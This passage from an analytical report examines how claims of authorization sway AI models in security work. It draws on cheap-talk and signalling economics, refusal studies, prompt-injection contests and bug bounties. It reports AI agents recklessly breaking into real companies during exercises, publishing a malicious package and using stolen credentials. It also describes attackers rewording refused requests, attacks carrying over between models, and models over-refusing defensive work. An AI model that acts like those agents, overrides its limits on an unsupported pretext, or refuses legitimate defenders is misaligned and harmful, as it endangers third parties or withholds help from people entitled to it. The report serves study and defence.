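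In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. The model used credentials it stole from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the system was real.

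In July, Anthropic viewed these incidents as mainly operational failures, saying the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise because they believed what they had been told. It largely abandoned that explanation in September, when it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* and disclosed a fourth case, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the original record, with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but generally continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It also regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

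The same caution applies to the criminals' logs. A model that repeats that a job is authorized and then does it might have done the job without the claim. The evidence is stronger when a model refused, was given the claim and then complied, as Gemini did with the supposed contestant. Even then, the rewording of the request may have mattered as much as the claim, and only a controlled test of refusals can separate the two effects.

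Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead with the attack significantly less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized it. Information about permission can therefore change what a model does, but a requester using a testing pretext will try to keep that information from the model.

The models in these incidents also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products, whereas the criminals got their results from products on general sale. Anthropic found that the screening programs on one of its public products, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three main incidents.

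### How the cases came to light

Most of the attackers combined the claim of an authorized test with another tactic, such as splitting up the work, storing standing instructions or turning off approval prompts. They also reworded requests that the model refused. A freelancer who turns down a suspicious client may remember the name and warn other people, but an attacker can often start again with a model in a new session with almost no effort.

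The known cases are a skewed sample. Google and Anthropic found theirs among their own users, while nearly all the others were discovered because attackers left their files exposed or used a server whose owner noticed. Check Point Research made the same observation about the operations in its digest, none of which the victims' own defenses uncovered. A careful attacker who ran an open-weight model on private hardware would probably appear in none of these reports. Failed pretexts are missing too, since an attacker who gives up after a refusal leaves no breached company to investigate. The cases show that the claim can work, but not how often it does.

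The organizations describing the cases also have their own interests. Gambit released its Mexican findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, and most of the other reports come from companies that sell security products or AI models.

The targets were mostly ordinary networks, websites and online accounts. None of these cases involved a stranger asking a model for prompt injections to use against a company's AI agent. The models' objections also tended to depend on details that such a request wouldn't contain. Claude objected in the Mexican case because the attacker wanted to delete logs, and the model in the Talos example objected after the user mentioned Android TVs. A request for twenty customer messages to test "our" booking agent would involve no log deletion or hijacked devices, so a model would have fewer reasons to object.

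## How much should a claim of authorization count?

A bare statement that a job is authorized should count for very little, because an attacker can type it as easily as an employee can. In attackers' logs, models have often accepted it anyway. Evidence also suggests that some models treat it as a reason for suspicion, so honest testers get worse results when they explain themselves. Since the 1970s, economists have studied when one person's word should change another's mind, and their results fit this problem well.

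### Talk that costs nothing

*Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines cheap talk as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". The client in the airline example uses cheap talk when he tells the freelancer that the booking agent is "ours". He loses nothing by saying so, the statement doesn't commit him to anything, and he gives her no way to check it.

The original model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't and sends a message about it, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The paper shows that the sender will typically reveal only a rough version of the truth, such as the range a number falls in, and that messages can be more informative when the two parties want more similar things.

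In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) illustrate this with a company, Rayco, that is hiring a worker named Sally for either a demanding job or an undemanding one. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, while Rayco thinks the odds are even. If Sally would be happiest in the job that matches her ability, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, so Rayco learns nothing by asking.

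Rayco has to rely on what it believed beforehand. In Farrell and Rabin's example, it gains 1 from putting a high-ability Sally in the demanding job, 3 from putting a low-ability Sally in the undemanding one, and nothing from a mismatch. If high and low ability are equally likely, the undemanding job gives Rayco 1.5 on average and the demanding job only 0.5, so Sally gets the undemanding job. If her ability really is high, she loses out because a less able person would have said the same thing, just as honest security testers lose out because an attacker would also claim to be authorized.

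Someone who wants an attack wants it whether or not the target's owner has agreed. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, no message can be informative in such a case, because the sender always wants the receiver to do the same thing. This result assumes that people lie whenever lying benefits them. Farrell and Rabin note that real people seem to lie less than that, though this probably doesn't apply to someone planning to defraud an airline.

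The freelancer has little reason to rely on the client's word about whether he has permission, but an honest client's word is still useful on other matters. If the airline really has ordered the test, she and the client both want her to stay away from the live payment system, so she can believe him about which systems to avoid.

### Signals that are harder to fake

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how employers could learn about applicants whose claims they can't trust. He argued that applicants can show their ability by doing something that a less able person would find harder. In his main example, education can show employers who is more productive even though it doesn't make anyone more productive.

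Some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 in money and effort, and the more productive ones 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else. If the required amount is 1.5 units, a less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1 and won't bother. A more productive worker spends 0.75 to gain 1, which is worth it, so the employer can tell them apart. The requirement has to be between 1 and 2 units, because below that everyone would meet it and above that nobody would. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice at any level and the employer would learn nothing.

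A claim of authorization fails Spence's condition because it is equally easy for everyone to make. An ownership check can meet the condition because the owner of a website can add a code to its domain records in a few minutes, while a stranger would first have to break into the account that controls those records.

A signed authorization letter used to take some effort to forge, but the attacker in the OALABS logs reportedly had an AI model write such documents. A letter is now hardly better evidence than a one-sentence claim of authorization, unless someone contacts the company named in it. The same is true of a long, professional-sounding explanation of the project.

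Reputation can also make a claim more credible. Spence wrote about applicants who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, and he treated costly signals as a substitute for that reputation. A testing firm that has served the same banks for years would lose a lot by lying about a job, while an attacker with a new account would lose only the account. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies cases between cheap talk and proof, where people can lie but lose something by doing so. A requester who signs a contract in their legal name is one such case, provided the name is real. FIN7 also offered recruits contracts, but from a company that didn't exist.

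### The sum, with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 20,000 people ask an AI model for help with attack work and that 100 of them (0.5%) are dishonest. Of the dishonest people, 90% claim authorization, but only 60% of the honest ones do, because many don't think to mention it. The check in the table is one that 95% of honest requesters and 2% of dishonest ones pass.

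| What the model learns | Honest requesters | Dishonest requesters | Chance of dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 19,900 | 100 | 0.5% |
| The requester claims authorization | 11,940 | 90 | 0.75% |
| The requester makes no claim | 7,960 | 10 | 0.13% |
| The requester passes the check | 18,905 | 2 | 0.01% |
| The requester fails the check | 995 | 98 | 9% |

The claim slightly raises the odds of dishonesty, while passing the check lowers them about fiftyfold. Each action multiplies the odds by the rate at which dishonest people do it, divided by the rate at which honest people do. That ratio is 90 divided by 60, or 1.5, for the claim and 2 divided by 95, or about 0.02, for the check. If both groups made the claim equally often, the ratio would be 1 and the claim would change nothing. If honest people made it more often, it would be mildly reassuring.

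The share of dishonest requesters is a guess, and it could be much higher among people who want working attacks on a particular company. If that share were one in five, a claim of authorization would raise the chance that a requester is dishonest to 27%, and passing the check would still lower it to about 0.5%.

The table also shows that refusing everyone who claimed authorization would turn away about 133 honest people for each dishonest one. Even the check, which is a good one, rejects ten honest people for every dishonest one it catches. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the model would otherwise provide. A 0.75% chance of helping a criminal is no reason to withhold an explanation of prompt injection, which anyone can look up, but it might be a reason to withhold a working attack on a bank's payment agent.

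### Students who explained themselves

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied how models treat people who actually have permission. It used 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024.

The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. Some of the highest refusal rates were for plainly defensive work, with 43.8% for system hardening (making a computer's settings more secure) and 34.3% for analyzing malware. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest.

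Models refused 21.8% of requests that stated authorization and 11.6% of those that didn't. Students may have mentioned permission mainly when they were asking for something risky, which alone could explain the gap. To test this, the researchers had a model remove the statement from the requests while keeping the technical content. Refusals on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. The refusal rate was highest when requests combined a stated authorization with attack vocabulary. Models refused half of those requests, compared with 28.7% of requests with the vocabulary alone.

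Campbell and colleagues suggest two explanations. A justification may alert the model that the request is sensitive, or models may have learned to associate such claims with people who use them as a trick.

The percentages are less precise than they look, because the researchers labeled requests by searching for keywords. Their keywords for authorization included "our network" and "competition" as well as "authorized", so a student who described a fault on "our network" was counted as claiming authorization.

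They also detected refusals by searching for set phrases, including a warning that something is "potentially malicious", which could easily appear in a helpful answer about a suspicious file. When three of the researchers labeled 200 answers by hand, they counted 35% as refusals, while the software counted 50%. So the true refusal rates are probably lower than the published ones. The difference between the groups could still be real, but only if the software's mistakes were spread fairly evenly between them.

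The rewriting test is the study's best evidence that the statement itself matters, but it is fairly weak. Judging by the published percentages, between 100 and 150 requests counted as stating authorization, so the fall from 21.8% to 13.7% is about ten fewer refusals. According to the paper, the rewritten requests were ones the models had refused. Models sometimes answer on a second attempt what they refused on the first, and the paper reports no rerun of the unchanged requests for comparison. The one rewrite it prints also keeps part of the student's explanation in different words.

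A larger limit is that every requester in the study was honest. The study can show that claiming authorization made refusal more likely for people who deserved help, but not whether such claims distinguish honest requesters from dishonest ones. That would require knowing how often dishonest requesters claim authorization.

Only about one in twenty of the students' requests contained the authorization keywords, which suggests that honest requesters claim authorization far less often than the 60% in the invented example. If dishonest requesters claimed it 90% of the time and honest ones only 5%, a claim would raise the chance that a requester is dishonest from 0.5% to about 8%. A model would then have some reason to be wary, though more than nine in ten of the people making the claim would still be honest. But the students were mostly asking for help with defense, and people asking for an attack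 may be much more likely to mention that they have permission.

### Newer models and dishonest requests

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the student study on 2026 models. The closest measurement of false refusals is in *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 150 real questions from a security forum. Three experts had sorted the questions into 50 benign, 50 ambiguous and 50 high-risk. Asked directly, the models answered nearly all the benign questions, failing once in 200 attempts on a subset of them. They fully answered 75.3% of the ambiguous questions, which included some where the asker's authorization was unclear.

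This suggests that current models seldom refuse plainly harmless security questions. It doesn't show how much they have improved, because forum questions differ from requests that students type during an attack, and the researchers didn't compare questions with and without a claim of permission. They did have to decide how much weight to give such claims when sorting the questions. One asker said he was testing his own website, but the experts still rated the question high-risk because he wanted to get around a limit on login attempts.

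Studies that include harmful requests have found that models give claims of authorization too much weight. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) reports that an unsupported claim of authorization made all nine open-weight models in one test more likely to approve harmful requests, raising average approval from 15.6% to 29.8%. This is the opposite of what happened to the students, so the effect of the claim probably varies. It may depend on the model, the request and what the model has to decide.

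In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) found that the same models could make both kinds of error, refusing harmless tasks and accepting harmful ones. When the targets were harmless practice servers that appeared at real web addresses, four of the eight models refused at least 99% of the tasks. The researchers then placed realistic flawed pages within the websites of hospitals, power companies and similar organizations, where they thought an agent should always refuse to attack. Six of the eight models refused at most 5% of these tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all of the harmless tasks and none of the realistic ones.

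When the researchers asked the models why they had gone ahead, permission stated in the instructions was among the most common reasons given. These explanations may not describe what drove the decisions, as Anthropic found when it re-examined its own incidents. The researchers also didn't compare the same tasks with and without the stated permission, so the size of its effect is unknown. Claude Opus 4.5 did ask, after the fact, to see documents proving authorization, but this didn't reassure Jones and colleagues because anyone could forge such documents.

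Models do better when the information about permission comes from a source that the requester doesn't control. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 135 pairs of office tasks. In one pair, a memo asks the agent to email a client's contact list to someone. A verified colleague wrote the memo in one version and an unverified outsider in the other, so the agent should send the list only in the first. A model passes a pair only if it gets both versions right, so a model that always helps or always refuses scores zero.

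Without any information about who wrote what, the models couldn't tell the two versions apart and passed 5.8% of pairs by luck. They passed 49% when the software running the agent added a label showing whether it had verified the author, along with a list of what the user was allowed to do. This supports the economists' point, because an outsider couldn't write the label himself. However, these were office tasks rather than security tests, and the label was assumed to be tamper-proof.

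Even with this information, the models failed to carry out 37% of the requests they should have accepted. The most common reason they gave was that the material, such as personnel data, was sensitive. Siu and colleagues calculated that automatically blocking every forbidden action would raise the pass rate only to 63%, because a block can't make a model do a job it has wrongly declined. Better evidence of permission therefore helps honest users only if the models act on it.

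### What false refusals cost

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was investigating an attack on its systems by an autonomous AI agent. Its security team asked leading commercial models to analyze the attack logs. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company complained that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

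The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished an analysis in hours that it said would normally take days. Fortune (2026) reported that the switch attracted more attention than the attack. The refusals didn't stop the investigation, but they kept the team from using its first choice of tool at a bad moment. They also led a legitimate user to a model that runs without the provider's monitoring, where nobody would notice criminal use.

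Campbell and colleagues argue that such refusals mainly hinder defenders, since attackers can use models without safeguards. This is partly right. The criminals whose logs have come to light often chose Claude and Codex, which suggests that they thought the commercial models were worth some trouble. They were refused too, but they had time to reword a request and try again, which a defender in the middle of a break-in may not have. An automated defensive agent may not be able to reword its requests.

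### Ignoring a claim and punishing it

If the difference measured in the student study is real, the models counted the claim of authorization against the students, rather than just discounting it because it is easy to make. A model that ignored the claim would refuse equally often with and without it.

Counting a claim of authorization against the person making it could be justified where dishonest people make the claim more often, as they do in the invented numbers. It mostly wasn't justified for the students' requests. Advice on making a server's settings more secure is safe to give to almost anyone, so it hardly matters whether the person asking has permission. For those requests, the better interpretation is that the models wrongly penalized defenders for explaining themselves. Permission matters a great deal when someone asks for a working attack, and a model then has good reason not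 to accept an unsupported claim as proof.

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that stated intent is unreliable and that developers should judge a request by its technical content. Most of the researchers work at Irregular, the firm that built the exercises in Anthropic's accidental attacks. Under their framework, developers consider how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm the attack could do and how much expertise it demonstrates. They weigh these against the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users need such help. For example, checking a private program for common flaws contributes little to an attack, but writing a program to exploit those flaws as well contributes much more.

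Linder and colleagues show why this might help with an example. Three leading models refused a request with a malicious introduction but accepted the same request with a different one. The refusal is a little less foolish than they imply, because an honest person has no reason to announce a criminal purpose, which makes the announcement good evidence of one. But attackers can easily leave it out, so a policy that depends on it will catch only the careless ones.

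A claim of authorization can be similarly useful when it conflicts with something else. Farrell and Rabin suggest that a listener start from what the words normally mean and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" In the Mexican case, Claude initially noticed that a bug bounty hunter wouldn't need to delete logs. A claim that names a company and a contact person also gives the attack-maker something to check. If the requester then becomes evasive, that is more informative than the claim itself.

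Linder and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can get around judgments of content by splitting up the work, as GTG-1002 did. Judging content also can't settle the airline case, because the airline's own testers, checking that a repair had worked, would want the same eight messages as a thief. The model would still need some evidence from the airline itself.

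## Why can an attack built on one AI agent work on another?

An attack on an AI agent is often text, and many agents run on the same few models, so text that misleads one company's agent can also mislead another's. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, took attacks that had beaten the most robust of 13 models and tried them on the others. The attacks worked 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. This weakens any check on who owns the system under test, because a requester can build a copy of someone else's agent, prove ownership of the copy, and ask for an attack on it that may also work on the original.

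### Owning the copy

A company that wants an agent usually rents a model from a developer, writes instructions for it and connects it to tools such as a booking system. The instructions and tools are the company's own, but anyone else can rent the same model, which generates the response to each customer's message.

In the airline example, the client could write instructions based on the airline's published refund rules and connect the model to an imitation booking system. His agent wouldn't match the airline's exactly, but he would own it. If the freelancer asked for proof of ownership, he could add a code to the domain records of his own website and sign a contract in his real name. She could then do the job without sending the airline any messages.

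Everything he told her about the system in front of her would be true, and he would be lying only about what the messages were for. He can authorize attacks on his copy, but the airline is still the target owner because he plans to use the messages against its agent.

Ordinary software has a milder version of this problem. An intruder can buy the same firewall a company uses and look for flaws in it at home. But many break-ins depend on something specific to the victim, such as a reused password or a server nobody updated, which the intruder wouldn't find by studying their own copy of the firewall.

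Attacks can also carry over when nobody has lied. If a second airline runs its agent on the same model and orders a legitimate security test, some of the messages in the report may also work on the first airline's agent. The second airline doesn't need the first one's permission to test its own system, and it may not realize that it now has attacks that work on a competitor's agent.

### Three contests

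Most of the evidence on transfer, where an attack built on one system also works on another, comes from public contests. Contestants produce thousands of working attacks, which the organizers can try on other models.

The Agent Red Teaming challenge ran for a month in spring 2025 on the Arena, a contest platform owned by the AI security company Gray Swan. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 44 simulated workplaces with agents running on 22 models. In one, the agent sold insulin for a drug company, and entrants tried to make it charge ten times the legal maximum. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Indirect injections worked nearly five times as often as direct ones. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 1.47% to 6.49%, according to Gray Swan.

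CAISI helped analyze the second contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. In late 2025, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models across 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. An attempt usually counted as a success only if it made the agent do something harmful and kept any sign of it out of the agent's final answer to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

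Microsoft ran the third, LLMail-Inject, from December 2024 to February 2025. Entrants wrote emails meant to make an AI email assistant use one of its tools without the user's permission. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports 208,095 different submissions from 839 people.

### How often attacks carried over

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena has the most detailed figures. After it ended, Dziemian and colleagues picked 2,679 successful attacks and ran them against all 13 models and two that hadn't taken part. The results depended heavily on which model an attack had first beaten. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 did well against every model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, worked 25% to 64% of the time against other weak models, 1% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5, and never against Opus 4.5.

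Dziemian and colleagues suggest that to get past strong safety training, an attack has to exploit something basic about how models follow instructions, while simpler tricks work on weaker models. That seems plausible, but only 44 of the attacks they tested had beaten Opus 4.5. Entrants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which may have made the attacks more transferable.

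The 2025 challenge showed a similar pattern. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou put the transfer rate at 15% to 50%, depending on the model. Zou and colleagues also found that models from the same developer tended to fail on the same attacks, and that the attacks worked on two models outside the contest.

Some attacks need only small edits to work in a new setting. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, one person wrote all 63 versions of a template that presented the agent's situation as a simulation. The template succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A requester who deceived one gifted entrant could therefore get an attack usable against many companies. That entrant might know little about security work. The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red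 teaming contest*.

The transfer percentages don't quite measure the risk from a copied agent. The researchers kept each scenario the same and changed the model. Someone copying the airline's agent would try to use the same model but would get some of the instructions and tools wrong. The reusable template is better evidence for that case because it worked across different jobs. Zou says that contest attacks also work on agents that companies use, which surprised him, but he gives no figures.

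Even attacks built on a perfect copy of the target wouldn't be fully reliable, because a model can respond differently to the same text each time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models.

The airline's client needs only one of the eight messages to work. If each had a 15% chance of succeeding on the real agent, the bottom of Zou's range, and the chances were independent, at least one would work 73% of the time. With a 2.5% chance each, the success rate of the full set of 2,679 attacks on Opus 4.5, the figure would be 18%. Both figures are probably too high for a single round of messages, because eight messages by one writer would tend to fail together. But the client can send them more than once. In the tests by Zou and colleagues, 10 to 100 tries with attacks from the contest were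 enough to make most models break their rules in nearly every scenario.

### What gets in the way

Contest entrants had advantages that the client would lack. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, they could read the whole conversation before their attack, and they knew which action they had to cause. The organizers also asked developers to switch off any filters around their models. The client would know his own copy just as well, but he would have to guess at the airline's private instructions, its tools and any filters.

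A poor guess can spoil an attack or make it easier to notice. *Learning to Inject* (2026) compares attackers who reuse a piece of text for one fixed goal with attackers who reuse it across different tasks and deployments. The agent did the user's job about as well as usual in the first case but less well in the second, which might make the user wonder what had gone wrong.

Whether an attack transfers also depends on the model. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested attacks that were automatically optimized using the internal workings of open-weight models, and found that they didn't transfer to leading commercial models. It also found that an attack's overall meaning mattered more than its precise wording. *SkillJect* (2026) studied malicious "skills", files that teach an agent how to do a particular job, and found that those built for one model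 often worked on others, though less well on GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

If a requester copies an agent using a free model, attacks that work on the copy may fail on the real agent. To make a closer copy, the requester would have to rent the same commercial model, and its developer could then notice the attacks. But honest testing of a company's own agent would look much the same to the developer.

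Attacks also work much less often after developers update their models, though many can still succeed. The attacks that Dziemian and colleagues reran worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. LLMail-Inject reports success rates from 22.8% to 58% for attacks replayed on newer models.

By late 2026 the best models had become harder to break. In a Gray Swan contest that ended on November 27, entrants succeeded on 0.3% of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the strongest and weakest of 24 models listed in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. These figures are for new attacks rather than reused ones, and nobody seems to have published a full comparison of how well attacks transfer between models of this generation. But if the earlier pattern holds, a company running its agent on one of the weaker models has reason to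 worry about attacks developed on almost any of the others.

A requester can also replace an attack that no longer works by asking for a new one. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained AI models to write prompt injections on a set of GitHub tasks, against agents running recent models, including two versions of GPT-5.6. The trained attackers also succeeded on shopping and everyday tasks, against some models they hadn't practiced on, and in a separate set of tests. In this case, the skill of writing attacks carried over rather than any particular text, so the attack-maker could learn on public practice tasks without needing the real target.

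The most encouraging result comes from *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026). Irarrázaval invited the public to email his agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to trick it into revealing a file of secrets. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and nobody succeeded.

However, Irarrázaval had told the agent not to reply, so the attackers learned very little from a failed email. The volume of emails also exposed the attack. After about 500, the agent noted in its memory that it was probably facing a coordinated security exercise, and Google suspended its email account because of the traffic. Someone with a copy of the agent could read every response, revise in private and then send the real agent only the messages that had worked on the copy. The experiment is good evidence that strangers find it hard to attack a strong model from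 outside, but it doesn't test what they could do after practicing on a copy.

### How a contest gets permission, and what it does with the attacks

Contest organizers mostly get permission by partnering with the model developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, paid for the prizes in the 2025 challenge, according to the rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*. Some developers also entered unreleased models. The drug company and the other businesses were fictional and their tools were simulated, so no outside business had to agree. Microsoft could get permission more easily because it supplied the platform that entrants attacked, according to MSRC's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025).

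Gray Swan's largest contest so far, held in the fall of 2026, worked in much the same way. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) confirms that Reflection entered its Beam model and helped pay for the contest. Kahn reports that Gray Swan runs the tests in sealed-off environments and bars entrants who ignore an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't.

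A list of sponsors doesn't show that every developer has agreed. Dziemian and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta as partners in designing the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, but the contest also included models from xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Some of these models had open weights, so the organizers could run them without the developer's help.

Entrants would also struggle to check permission model by model, because Gray Swan hides the models' names. Under its 2025 rules, anyone who tried to identify the models could be disqualified. Entrants also had to keep successful attacks private until 30 days after the competition ended. Gray Swan's *Proving Ground*, a standing practice challenge, has the same privacy rule. Hiding the names helps keep the comparison fair, and keeping attacks private may give developers time to respond.

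Both rules would work just as well for a fake contest. Entrants wouldn't know whose agent they were attacking, and they couldn't compare notes until the organizer had what it wanted. No such contest appears in the known cases, but Bastion Secure also had plausible reasons for its odd rules. An entrant could check by contacting a named sponsor, using contact details found independently, and asking whether it was taking part.

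The three contests released their results differently. Microsoft's researchers released everything, including the code and the full set of submissions. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 attacks from the 2025 challenge for a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. They planned to release the test cases but keep the leaderboard private, partly to limit misuse.

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena restricted access to its data the most. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute received all the data. Developers that took part received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones. The public got the testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL, none of which had worked on any closed model. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes these attacks as safe to publish because they don't endanger proprietary systems.

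Given the transfer results, it makes sense to withhold the attacks that beat strong models, since they are the most likely to work elsewhere. The case for publishing the other 95 is weaker than Dziemian and colleagues suggest, because they overlook companies whose agents run on Qwen itself. But withholding attacks also means that a small business that rents a model can't try them on its own agent, although Dziemian and colleagues offer to run the full benchmark on request.

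Gray Swan has a commercial use for unpublished attacks. In 2025 it told contest entrants that it didn't train its own defenses on their work. On its website, it now advertises security tests that use attacks discovered by more than 23,000 people, and it says most of these attacks are unpublished. It also advertises a filter that it says is trained on attacks that work against the latest models. Entrants' work can therefore become part of a paid service, even when the contest is genuine and every developer has agreed to it.

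### Checking the owner of a copy

The ownership check worked well in the earlier hypothetical example because only 2% of dishonest requesters could pass it. Copied agents would change that percentage. The other assumptions in the table are the same as before. There are 100 dishonest people among 20,000 requesters, and 95% of the honest ones pass the check.

| Dishonest requesters who pass | Chance of dishonesty after passing | Chance of dishonesty after failing |
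|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.01% | 9% |
| 30% | 0.16% | 6.6% |
| 90% | 0.47% | 1% |

If 90% of dishonest requesters have a copy to show, passing the check barely lowers the attack-maker's estimate of the chance of dishonesty from its initial 0.5%. The check would still turn away 995 honest people but would now catch only 10 dishonest ones. Even if one requester in five were dishonest to begin with, passing would lower the chance of dishonesty only from 20% to about 19%.

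Nobody has measured how many dishonest requesters would build a copy. The number may be small now, because the attackers whose logs have become public often got what they wanted just by claiming permission. But if more attack-makers required proof of ownership, more attackers would have a reason to build copies, and passing the check would be weaker evidence of honesty. The check would still strongly protect the airline's live system from attack during the test.

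The copy may reveal the client's real target. It has to resemble the airline's agent to be useful, so its instructions may include the airline's refund rules, fare names or routes. The freelancer could search the web for a few distinctive phrases, and if they led to a company her client hadn't mentioned, she could ask that company about the test. A careful client would reword the rules first, but each change could make the copy a worse guide to the real agent.

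## Who pays for attacks on AI systems, and who ends up with them?

A person with a working attack on an AI system can sell it openly to the affected company or to a third party that passes it on. Criminals also trade in such attacks, though much of what they offer is free or unproven. Prices are low compared with those for attacks on phones and other ordinary software, which can sell for millions of dollars. In all these markets, the person who made the attack has little say over who uses it afterward.

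### Mozilla's bounty on other companies' models

Mozilla, best known for the Firefox browser, runs a bounty program called 0DIN (short for 0Day Investigative Network) that buys attacks on other companies' AI. 0DIN's *Program Scope* names models from 14 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These are its main prices:

| What the attack achieves | Listed price |
|---|---|
| Getting restricted content out of a model (a jailbreak) | $500 to $1,000 |
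| Escaping the closed environment in which a model runs code | $2,500 |
| Planting harmful or misleading data in what a model reads or produces | $5,000 |
| Revealing a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior | $15,000 |

0DIN also pays for attacks on applications, as long as the attack starts with a prompt injection and makes the application do something unauthorized, such as leaking data or running a command. It wants applications that are in common use, so a single airline's booking agent probably wouldn't qualify.

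Mozilla is therefore asking for attacks on systems it doesn't own, much as the freelancer's client did in the airline example. Its terms, updated in October 2026, don't require the developer's consent for payment. But Mozilla says publicly what it does with the attacks and tries to tell the developer about them. So a buyer who doesn't own the target isn't necessarily dishonest.

But 0DIN learns of a flaw before the developer does. A researcher can start by sending 0DIN a short summary, and within three business days 0DIN replies with a likely price if the flaw qualifies. The researcher then sends the full attack, and 0DIN tries to confirm within two weeks that it works. 0DIN tries to contact the developer only after agreeing on a contract with the researcher. The developer then gets an overview and can ask for the full report. Mozilla may hold a working attack for a couple of weeks before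 the developer hears of it. The terms don't require Mozilla to notify the developer if the researcher turns down the contract, but they allow Mozilla to use every submission.

For a flaw in an application, the developer then has up to 120 days to fix it before 0DIN publishes the details. If 0DIN can't reach the developer in three attempts over two weeks, it publishes within 30 days. For a flaw in a model, 0DIN publishes once it decides the attack no longer has much effect on mainstream models. This could leave a company exposed if its agent runs on an older or less popular model, because the same attack often works on several models. Of the 31 disclosures in an index on 0DIN's website, 29 are for attacks on multiple models.

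Subscribers to 0DIN's threat feed also get attacks. Those on paid plans can read the prompts that worked and the models' responses. Users of the free plan can download sets of automated tests, called probes, based on jailbreaks that 0DIN has disclosed. 0DIN also offers a scanner that runs such tests on a schedule, including tests made from validated bounty submissions. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* describes a free version of the scanner, which works on anything with a prompt interface.

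It isn't clear whether paying customers can see an attack before the developer has fixed it. Each report in the feed has a publication status, which suggests that some may not be public yet.

This wide circulation lets a small business that rents a model test its agent against attacks that have worked elsewhere, which the secrecy of some red-teaming contests prevents. But a thief could use the same tests. The paid plans also include leaked system prompts, the hidden instructions that companies give their AI products. These would help someone build a closer copy of an agent whose prompt had leaked.

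### OpenAI's bounty on its own agents

In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for its own products. It accepts prompt injections that hijack a user's agent, for example by getting ChatGPT's agent to leak the user's private information. An attack has to work at least half the time to qualify.

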